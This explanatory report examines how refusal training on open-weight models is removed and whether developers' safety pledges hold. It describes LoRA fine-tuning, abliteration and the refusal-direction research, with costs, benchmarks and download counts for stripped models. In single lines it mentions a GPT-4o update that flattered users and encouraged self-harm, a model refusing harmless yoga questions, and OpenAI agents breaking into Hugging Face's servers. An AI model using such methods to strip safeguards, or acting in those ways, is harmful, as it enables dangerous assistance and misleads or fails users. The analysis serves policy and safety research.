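# Removable refusal training and the safety pledges of open-weight AI developers

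## Open weights, refusal training and the layers of protection around a model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its learned parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Developers usually train both open-weight and closed models to refuse requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. Several open-weight developers have also signed public pledges, at the White House in 2023 and around the Seoul AI summit in 2024, to put safeguards on what they build. But anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity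 professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on an open-weight model "effectively meaningless". Whether he is right depends on the safeguard, because a model has several, in different places.

### What pretraining puts in and what refusal training changes

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and a weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and a few have trillions. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and has it predict each next fragment. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights come to store knowledge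 of grammar, history, programming and organic chemistry, along with whatever the text contained about pathogens or explosives. The resulting "base model" continues any text it receives and has little tendency to refuse.

Refusal training comes after pretraining. The developer shows the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or has people rate its answers and rewards the ones they approve of, until the model reliably refuses such requests. This costs far less than pretraining. It trains the model's answers without targeting the underlying knowledge, so a model can score perfectly in refusal training and still retain everything it learned about the forbidden subject.

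There is decent evidence that this is roughly what happens. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, open with a passage in which Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact underneath, so that a little more training brings them back. A broader version of the idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects how it responds. Critics have complained that nobody defined "knowledge" well enough to test this. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. They measure how hard a task T is for someone who already has a model's weights θ by the length of the shortest program P that uses those weights and reaches a target score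 δ:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

If the shortest program that performs a task well is long without the model and short with it, the weights already contained most of what the task needs. Nobody can compute the minimum length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built working programs and used their lengths as upper bounds. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to strong performance on some of their tasks. By comparison, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up about 14 gigabytes. Checkpoints from different stages of training showed that pretraining made strong performance possible, though it could still require programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

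Those tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, not refusal, so the result bears on safety training only by analogy. A standing objection to the hypothesis is that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive post-training, which looks like more than a change of manner. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, adds that studies locating refusal in particular components of particular models do not show that all safety behaviour is a detachable filter. The question of pledges requires only the weaker claim that refusal training changes whether a model answers much more than it changes what the model could answer.

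### Changing a finished model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. A clinic might use a few thousand of its own letters to teach a general model how its doctors write discharge notes. Fine-tuning is an ordinary commercial service, and most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in its refusals.

With other examples the same operation strips safeguards out, and then it counts as tampering: changing a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) so that its safeguards stop working. Taking the speed limiter off an electric scooter is a fair comparison, since the motor could always go faster. Tampering need not involve training at all. Abliteration is an edit to the weights that suppresses the tendency to refuse, and it is popular: CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search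 term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "tampering" differently, for secret interference while a system is under development.)

Tamper resistance is how much effort, data and computing it takes to undo a safeguard while keeping the model useful. It is similar to the rating manufacturers give some safes for how many minutes they hold out against a burglar with tools. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make this burdensome. The definition requires the model to stay useful because an attacker who removes the refusals but is left with a model that talks nonsense has gained nothing.

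Other methods target the dangerous knowledge itself. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Data filtering leaves the dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. The results have differed so far, and knowledge removed by unlearning has tended to return. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a paper on when to introduce specialised data, cites two studies which found that behaviour acquired in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour added later.

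### Six layers, and what is left of them after publication

Suppose someone asks a closed model, which its developer runs as an online service, for help with a dangerous virus. The relevant papers may never have been in the model's training data, or the developer may have tried to remove what it learned from them. If the model has the knowledge, refusal training should make it decline. If a cleverly worded prompt gets past the refusal (a "jailbreak"), a separate filter may catch the answer, a monitor may flag the account, and the developer can ban the user or take the model offline. The filters, monitors and account checks are service-side safeguards, which the developer runs around a hosted model and which are not included when a model's weights are released.

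| Layer | Typical safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the training data | Data filtering | Survives; an attacker has to teach the missing material or supply it with the question |
| What the model knows | Unlearning | Travels with the weights, but moderate fine-tuning has so far brought the knowledge back |
| What the model will say | Refusal training | Travels with the weights; cheap to remove |
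| What surrounds the model | Filters and monitors | Lost; the user can leave them out |
| Who may use it | Account checks and bans | Lost; anyone with a copy can run it |
| Whether access can end | Rollback or withdrawal | Lost; existing copies keep working |

The entry on filters needs a qualification, because a developer can publish a filter alongside the model, and a company that runs the model for its own customers has good reason to switch it on. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports on joint guidance in which Microsoft and Nvidia tell such companies to supply input filtering, output moderation and access limits themselves, because safeguards run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable". This is sensible advice for a company such as a bank, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to remove the filter.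 Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the model can easily switch the filter off.

They also give the clearest example of a developer losing the power to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, by their count, is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user needs only one surviving copy. In a recent example from the account layer, Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported their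 accounts, according to CBS News. Anthropic would not have seen the conversations if the model had been running on the customers' own computers.

Closed models are also vulnerable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, mentions a competition that found over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI products. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work that used this kind of access to remove a closed model's protections. But the host of a closed model can fix the vulnerability or close the attacker's account. Once the weights are published, the only safeguards left are those inside the weights, and anyone can attack their own copy for as long as they like.

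So Cappos is right about filters, account checks and withdrawal, and close to right about refusals, but his verdict goes too far on training data. The *Singapore Consensus* calls curating and filtering that data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. It does not claim that this safeguard is unbreakable, and a model can still use information it never learned if a user pastes in a document containing it.

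### Who publishes weights, and why

A large and varied group of companies now releases open weights. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot with Kimi, Zhipu with GLM and Xiaomi with MiMo. Mistral is French. In the United States, Meta published the Llama series and more recently Muse Glimmer, which Singh, in *Knowledge Nugget*, describes as small enough to run on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. OpenAI, whose main business is selling access to closed models, released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight release since 2019. Google has Gemma and Nvidia has Nemotron. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, and Amazon followed with Ergo in December.

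Most open-weight models are not open source by the accepted definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the definition requires. If a developer says it filtered dangerous material out of the data, outsiders generally cannot check the data itself and have to test the model instead.

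These models are also close behind the best closed ones. Mozilla puts the average lag at about four months, while the *Singapore Consensus* gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that lag holds, abilities now available only through a closed developer's filters will be downloadable within about a year.

Models are expensive to build, but companies that give away the weights can sell related services. Thinking Machines expects its revenue from Tinker, a platform on which customers fine-tune models, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. Amazon lets users run Ergo on their own hardware or on its cloud service, which uses Amazon's chips. Amazon also released the model because no American company of its reputation was offering an open-weight model, one of its vice presidents said in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier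 AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publishing the weights lets the model spread more widely on other companies' machines than it could on Moonshot's alone. An analyst at Counterpoint, in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, thinks open models may steer work towards a company's cloud and hardware but considers lasting revenue uncertain.

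National ambition is also a factor. *China Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents open weights as affordable technology for poorer countries and as an answer to a Western oligopoly. It cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year.

There is also a public-interest case for open weights, separate from any company's business plan. Researchers can study a complete model, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model when no company would build one for them. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers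 that month, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of the investigators' work as a suspected attack, and Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign the letter. He wrote days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

Most of these reasons depend on people being able to change the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the company released the full weights so that people can "make it their own", but doing so uses the same operation that removes refusals. A developer that releases open weights therefore cannot just lock them. It would need a safeguard that lets the clinic adapt the model for its discharge notes but prevents someone who wants a weapon from removing the refusals.

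Is a company's signed pledge to put safeguards on an open-weight model empty today, when the company knows that anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusal training? And could tamper-resistant training, unlearning or data filtering improve enough for a company that releases open weights to keep that pledge?

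## Llama 2 and its successors: what it costs to remove refusals

Meta put a good deal of work into Llama 2's refusals before releasing the model in July 2023. More than 350 people spent several months trying to provoke harmful answers, according to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on the model. Annotators wrote a few thousand examples of safe replies to hostile requests. They then compared the model's answers and picked the safest, and Meta used their choices to train a second model that scored answers for safety. The safety data came to about 100,000 samples, compared with about 900,000 for helpfulness. In one example from the paper, an early version of the model wrote a scam email asking for $10,000, while the finished version refused the same request and called such emails unethical.

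Meta deliberately left toxic text, meaning hateful or abusive writing, in Llama 2's pretraining data. Its classifier found such text in about 0.2 percent of documents. Meta reasoned that a model trained on hate speech is better at detecting it, and models trained on less filtered data had needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. It also acknowledged that the raw model therefore needs further safeguards before deployment. Much of Llama 2's protection depended on the training that followed.

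### The experiment of October 2023

Three months after the release, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone that training in the chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used a single graphics processor (GPU) and spent less than $200 to rent it and produce the training examples. They also undid the safety training in Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral.

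Lermen and his co-authors measured the result by giving the models harmful requests and counting refusals. On AdvBench, a set of 520 such requests, the original Llama 2 models refused almost everything and the altered 70B model refused five. The researchers thought AdvBench was repetitive, since 24 of its requests were slight variations on one question about bombs, so they wrote a second test of 783 questions on subjects from harassment to hacking. The original 70B model refused 744 of those and the altered one refused five. When they added 103 requests about copyright, a subject their training examples had not covered, the altered model's refusal rate rose to 1.9 percent. A person read all 886 answers to catch refusals that the automatic count had missed.

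Fine-tuning also removed refusals far more thoroughly than prompting did. With a simple prompt trick, the unaltered Llama 2 models still refused 35 to 55 percent of AdvBench requests, whereas the altered 7B and 70B models refused none.

The experiment counted refusals without measuring the quality of the answers, so a model that gives wrong instructions for making a weapon scores the same as one that gives correct instructions. Lermen and colleagues accepted that the models of the day could do only limited damage. They concluded that safety training does not effectively prevent misuse once the weights are public, and that a developer should assess the risk from fine-tuning before releasing a model. They noted that Meta's paper described its safety training in detail but did not discuss an attacker who fine-tunes the model. They did not publish their altered models, their examples or their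 exact method.

### Llama 3 in under an hour

Keeping the method private did not delay the removal of refusals for long. In July 2024, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) described removing them from Meta's next generation of models. With standard fine-tuning methods and one processor, this took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8B model, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70B model. The paper's abstract gives shorter times of one minute and 30 minutes, apparently for newer methods. A free online computing service could also be used to remove the 8B model's refusals in half an hour.

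The reported cost fell from $200 the previous October to $2.50 for a 70B model nine months later, but the real fall was probably less than eightyfold. Volkov's figure covers only processor time, and he reused training examples from his group's earlier projects, whereas the $200 also covered examples. The longer trend is still clear from Volkov's estimates that removing a model's safety training took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

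The more important result may be that the fine-tuning produces an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of the same Llama 3 model can attach to remove its refusals immediately. The weights of a 70B model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. Only one person has to spend the few dollars on fine-tuning, because everyone else can download the file for free.

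### Why so little training is enough

Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning in general has become cheap. A large model stores most of its weights in big square or rectangular tables of numbers, called matrices. In the 70B Llama models, a typical one has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 numbers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, the method in the title of the 2023 experiment, leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

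W′ = W + BA

If B has 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, each contains 65,536 numbers. This "rank 8" update trains 131,072 numbers instead of 67 million, or about 0.2 percent as many. The reduction is usually greater across a whole model, because people often update only some of the matrices. Volkov puts it at three to four orders of magnitude. Training fewer numbers takes less memory and computing, and produces a smaller file to share.

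This arithmetic makes fine-tuning as cheap for a clinic that wants a model to write discharge notes as it is for an attacker. Fine-tuning can restore the forbidden answers cheaply because the knowledge of chemistry is still in the model, under the "wrapper". The attacker only has to reverse the small change that taught the model to refuse, and doesn't have to teach it chemistry from scratch.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found that a single "direction" largely controlled refusal in each. A model represents each fragment of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a pattern across that list that can be strong or weak at any moment. Erasing the refusal direction made the models stop refusing most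 harmful requests. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones too, and one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Abliteration is based on editing the model's weights to make the erasure permanent. The edit requires no training and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70B model at less than $5. On a standard test of harmful requests, it succeeded 78 percent of the time with Qwen 72B. With Llama 2 70B, it succeeded only 4.4 percent of the time when Meta's default instructions to the model were in place, and 62.9 percent without them. The instructions offer little protection, since anyone running the model can leave them out.

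The single direction is a simplification. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared eleven kinds of refusal in a 9B model, including refusals of dangerous requests, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and most pairs of directions had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of the eleven had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The difference was mainly in the style of the refusal. After the direction for dangerous requests was erased, the models still refused 30 to 50 percent of the vague or impossible requests.

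The refinement changes little for anyone relying on refusals as a safeguard, because the refusals that collapsed were those of dangerous requests. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for larger or future models. They also said they did not know what the direction represents. It could be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

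Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training. The clinic could make its model less likely to refuse harmful requests just by fine-tuning it to write discharge notes.

### What a stripped model keeps

To see whether the models stayed useful, each of these teams compared general test scores before and after removal.

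| Model | Source | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Lermen and colleagues | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 62 | 63 |
| Llama 2 70B | Lermen and colleagues | Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 82 | 83 |
| Mixtral | Lermen and colleagues | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 68.3 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Arditi and colleagues | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Arditi and colleagues | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.2 | 90.8 |
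| Llama 3 70B | Arditi and colleagues | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 61.8 | 59.5 |

Most of these differences are too small to matter, but abliterated models consistently did worse on TruthfulQA. Its questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models learn to refuse, so a change is not very surprising.

Most of these tests, however, ask a model to choose among given answers, and a model can still choose well when its writing has got worse. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, had another model grade free-form answers to harmless trivia questions. Models whose safeguards they had removed by fine-tuning scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, though bigger models lost less. Abliterated models answered about as well as before. The claim that removing refusals leaves performance untouched, based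 largely on multiple-choice scores, is therefore a little too strong for fine-tuning, particularly of small models, though it holds up better for abliteration.

The main purpose of the study was to measure how much more dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards go. Dombrowski and her co-authors tested Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion. A direct test would need realistic questions about weapons along with expert answers, and publishing such a thing would be a hazard in itself. They used a substitute made of two measurements:

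effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, whose questions are harmless on their own. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. Each model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, and the "safety gap" is the difference in score between the original model and the version with its refusals removed.

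Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5 percent for most of the original models to as much as 95 percent. Accuracy in biology rose with size, from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest. Suppose both models complied with 5 percent of dangerous requests before removal and 95 percent after. Multiplying accuracy by compliance, the small model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The original models look almost equally safe, but the large one can give much more accurate help with dangerous requests once its safeguards are removed.

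Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both families: the gap widens as models grow. It follows that a developer who tests only the finished, refusing model will see a low and nearly flat score, however much dangerous knowledge each new generation picks up. (Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, with a much higher compliance rate than its siblings even before removal.)

The result covers only two model families, and none of the models had safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions about the same science. If it is less accurate on dangerous requests, the score overstates the danger. A model that does well on a multiple-choice biology test may still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work. The direction of the trend is easier to trust than the size of any one gap,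 because it depends only on larger models knowing more and keeping that knowledge after their refusals are removed.

### Stripped copies, ready to download

By 2026, removing refusals no longer required a researcher. In May of that year the Financial Times used free software to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Its report, republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, also describes tests with Alice, an AI safety company. A stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room and wrote code to steal credit card details. The stripped Llama model gave the lethal dose of a poison, which is standard textbook information, so the test is better evidence that the refusals were gone than that the model had become a serious weapon.

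Google replied that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what its models can do before release and holds back any that pose a catastrophic risk, unless it can sufficiently mitigate that risk. Although both companies have pledged safeguards, neither Google nor the person close to Meta said that the refusals would survive a model's release.

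Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the software, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total. He said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in his tool looking popular. For comparison, Volkov noted that a good version of Llama 3 70B with refusals removed took 20 days to appear in 2024.

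An independent count broadly supports this. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026. People produced about 89 a month until Weidmann's tool came out in late 2025, and about 338 afterwards, a little over half of them with the tool. That is roughly 800 originals from the tool by early March, so his figure of 3,500 probably includes repackaged copies as well as later models.

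Repackaged copies make all such totals hard to interpret. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July, using a wider set of labels. CBS News' count of more than 8,000 dates from around the start of October. The three counts rest on different searches, so they don't form a consistent series. They also count website entries, many of which are the same model in a different format. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies of stripped models, about 2.4 for every original. It sorted the entries with a language model and did not check how often the sorting was right.

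Compressed copies of stripped models matter to users because they can run on an ordinary computer. Of the entries 10a Labs identified, 41 percent had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop or a gaming machine. Someone who wants a model without refusals can now download one without doing any fine-tuning or knowing how abliteration works. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it". The safety gap is narrower for small models, which makes their popularity mildly reassuring, but today's small models are much better than those of a few years ago. Volkov noted that the 8B Llama 3 matched the first 65B Llama on a standard knowledge test.

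The copies also make takedowns less effective, even though just three accounts had produced 52 percent of the compressed versions. One of the three, which had 936 stripped models, disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models continue to circulate. Stokel-Walker found in November that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up.

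Much less is known about what people do with these models, because developers can't see how a model is used on someone's own computer. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that were built around stripped models, and classed a quarter of them as plainly malicious. The rest could have been used for good or bad ends. Respectable uses include testing a company's defences and simulating a terrorist plot for the police. Weidmann defends his tool on different grounds. He told NPR, in a story carried by WXXI News, that a handful of companies decide what a model may say, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power.

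Some companies host uncensored models themselves, so users don't need to download one. 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, which sells access to such models. In September 2026, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, Abliteration.ai began selling browser access to open-weight models with their refusals removed, including a version of GLM-5.3. The company says its customers are security teams who need to imitate attackers. It offers them a moderation layer for adding their own guardrails, but at launch it had no robust way of checking who they were.

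## The White House and Seoul pledges: does removable refusal make them empty?

Meta, Google and OpenAI have all signed public safety pledges, and all three publish models whose refusals other people can quickly remove. Whether that breaks a pledge depends on what the company promised. Open-weight developers have signed four main pledges since 2023, but they did not promise outright in any of them that a model would refuse harmful requests, let alone that it would keep refusing after someone altered it.

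### What the companies signed

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). In the full text, *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the companies agreed to red-team each major new model, meaning that their own staff and outside experts would attack it to see whether it would help with weapons or hacking. They also agreed to publish the results and to support research on making AI systems more robust against misuse. The eight commitments include nothing about refusal training or publishing weights. The introduction gives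 companies "a duty to make sure their products are safe", but the next sentence explains this as a duty to test the models and make the results public, not to guarantee safety.

The commitments about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant better than GPT-4. Llama 2, released in July 2023, the same month as the commitments, was weaker than GPT-4, so the cheap removal of its refusals that October broke no promise in this document. The wording leaves unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or changes as the industry advances. If it changes, a company whose models always trail the best ones by a few months would never be covered.

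The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024, go much further. In the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, including those from "foreseeable use and misuse", and to consider how well its mitigations (measures to reduce risk) work. Each would set thresholds above which a severe risk is intolerable, and deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. If mitigations could not achieve that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". These promises are also limited in scope, since they apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

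The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in January 2025 that Zhipu was still the only Chinese signatory. The next month MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined, along with Nvidia and the Californian company Magic, bringing the total to 20.

Most of the Chinese companies that publish weights signed a different pledge. In December 2024 an industry alliance issued safety commitments with 17 initial signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) provides an English text, which translates DeepSeek's name literally as "DeepQuest". Of the four pledges, only this one has a clause on open release. The companies agreed to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", without specifying which measures are appropriate. They also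 promised to test models before release and to tell the public about potential risks, but they did not promise to withhold a model that was too dangerous. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, signed neither this pledge nor the Seoul one.

In July 2025 Chinese research bodies published a successor to these commitments. Secrss, a Chinese security news site, reports that the new version added sections on preventing risks from frontier AI and on international cooperation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

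The most recent pledge is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Donald Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge. None of the clauses The Tribune quotes mentions weights or open release.

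That omission makes part of the accord hard to apply to an open-weight model. The companies promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment". Meta can monitor a model while training it and can monitor the copy it hosts, but not the copies on other people's computers. Either "deployment" refers only to a company's own services, and the promise doesn't cover downloaded copies, or Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI have promised something they cannot do for some of their models.

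### Protection for weights until the day of release

Two of the pledges require companies to protect model weights, but only weights they haven't released. In the White House commitments of 2023, the companies agreed to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They also agreed to limit access to employees who need it, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely. The Seoul signatories repeated this wording and also listed "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example mitigation.

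Meta therefore promised to protect a model from theft even though it might release the model publicly a month later. That promise is compatible with open release because the White House text treats unreleased weights partly as valuable intellectual property, which an owner can give away. Secrecy before release also serves safety, because if testing shows that a model is too dangerous to publish, an open developer can withhold it only if nobody has already stolen it.

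But a company's duty to protect the weights ends when it publishes them, which is also when strangers can start altering the model. The companies did not promise anything to replace that protection. A closed developer, by contrast, has to keep protecting its weights for as long as they remain secret.

### Three meanings of "implement safeguards"

Suppose a company promises to implement safeguards and publishes a model with well-trained refusals. A day later, a copy with the refusals removed appears on Hugging Face. There are three possible answers to whether the company has kept its promise.

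- **Safeguards at release.** The company kept its promise, because the model had refusals on Monday. What happened on Tuesday is irrelevant.
- **Obligation of means.** The company had to make a proper effort against foreseeable misuse. Whether it kept its promise depends on what it did before Monday: whether it tested the model with the refusals removed, considered leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and seriously considered not publishing.
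- **Obligation of result.** The company had to hold misuse down after release. Whether it kept its promise depends on what people do with the stripped copy, however careful the company was.

Lawyers in France and some other countries use the last two terms for contracts. A surgeon normally owes a patient competent treatment and doesn't guarantee a cure, whereas a courier who agrees to deliver a parcel has to deliver it.

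| Pledge | Some signatories that publish weights | Reading that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Meta, Google, OpenAI | Obligation of means: test, report, do research |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Meta, Mistral, Zhipu, Nvidia, MiniMax, 01.AI | Obligation of means, with a duty to hold back a model judged too risky |
| Chinese industry, December 2024 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax | Safeguards at release, or a loose obligation of means |
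| White House accord, September 2026 | Meta, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI | Obligation of means: monitor, audit, correct |

The Chinese commitments come closest to requiring only that safeguards exist at release, since a company can call almost any measure "appropriate". But the word still implies some standard, and a measure that was designed for a hosted service, or that a stranger can undo in minutes, is hard to call appropriate for an open release.

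The Seoul pledge is the hardest to classify. The duty to assess foreseeable misuse is an obligation of means. The rule on deployment also depends on the company's own judgement of the remaining risk, so a company that judged honestly and carefully but turned out to be wrong would not have broken it. But the signatories also agreed to look for additional mitigations as needed "to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds", which is close to an obligation of result.

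A pledge that risk will "remain" below a threshold is harder for an open releaser to keep. If a closed model proves more dangerous than its developer thought, or new tools make it more dangerous, the developer can add a filter. An open releaser can't add anything to the copies people already have, so to keep risk below the threshold for years, it has to leave a margin at release for later discoveries.

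### The argument that the pledges are empty

People who dismiss these pledges rarely set out the argument in full. It might go like this:

1. An open releaser that signs one of these pledges promises to put safeguards on its model.
2. Once the weights are public, refusal training is the only safeguard left.
3. Anyone who wants to misuse the model can remove its refusals, or download a copy without them, at almost no cost.
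4. A safeguard that people can remove at almost no cost prevents no misuse.
5. A promise of safeguards that prevent no misuse is empty.

If all five premises are true, the pledge is empty for open releasers.

The third premise is well supported. Removing the refusals from a large model costs a few dollars, and thousands of copies with the refusals already removed are available for free. The companies hardly dispute it. Meta, Mistral and Nvidia were among the first signatories of the industry letter of July 2026, in which the signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

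The first premise leaves out most of what the companies promised. They also agreed to test models, publish the results, set thresholds and hold back a model that exceeds them. A company can break those promises however weak its refusals are, and some apparently have. The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit in France, a deadline outsiders can check without removing any model's refusals. By March, twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's list included Meta and Nvidia but not Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI, which all publish weights.

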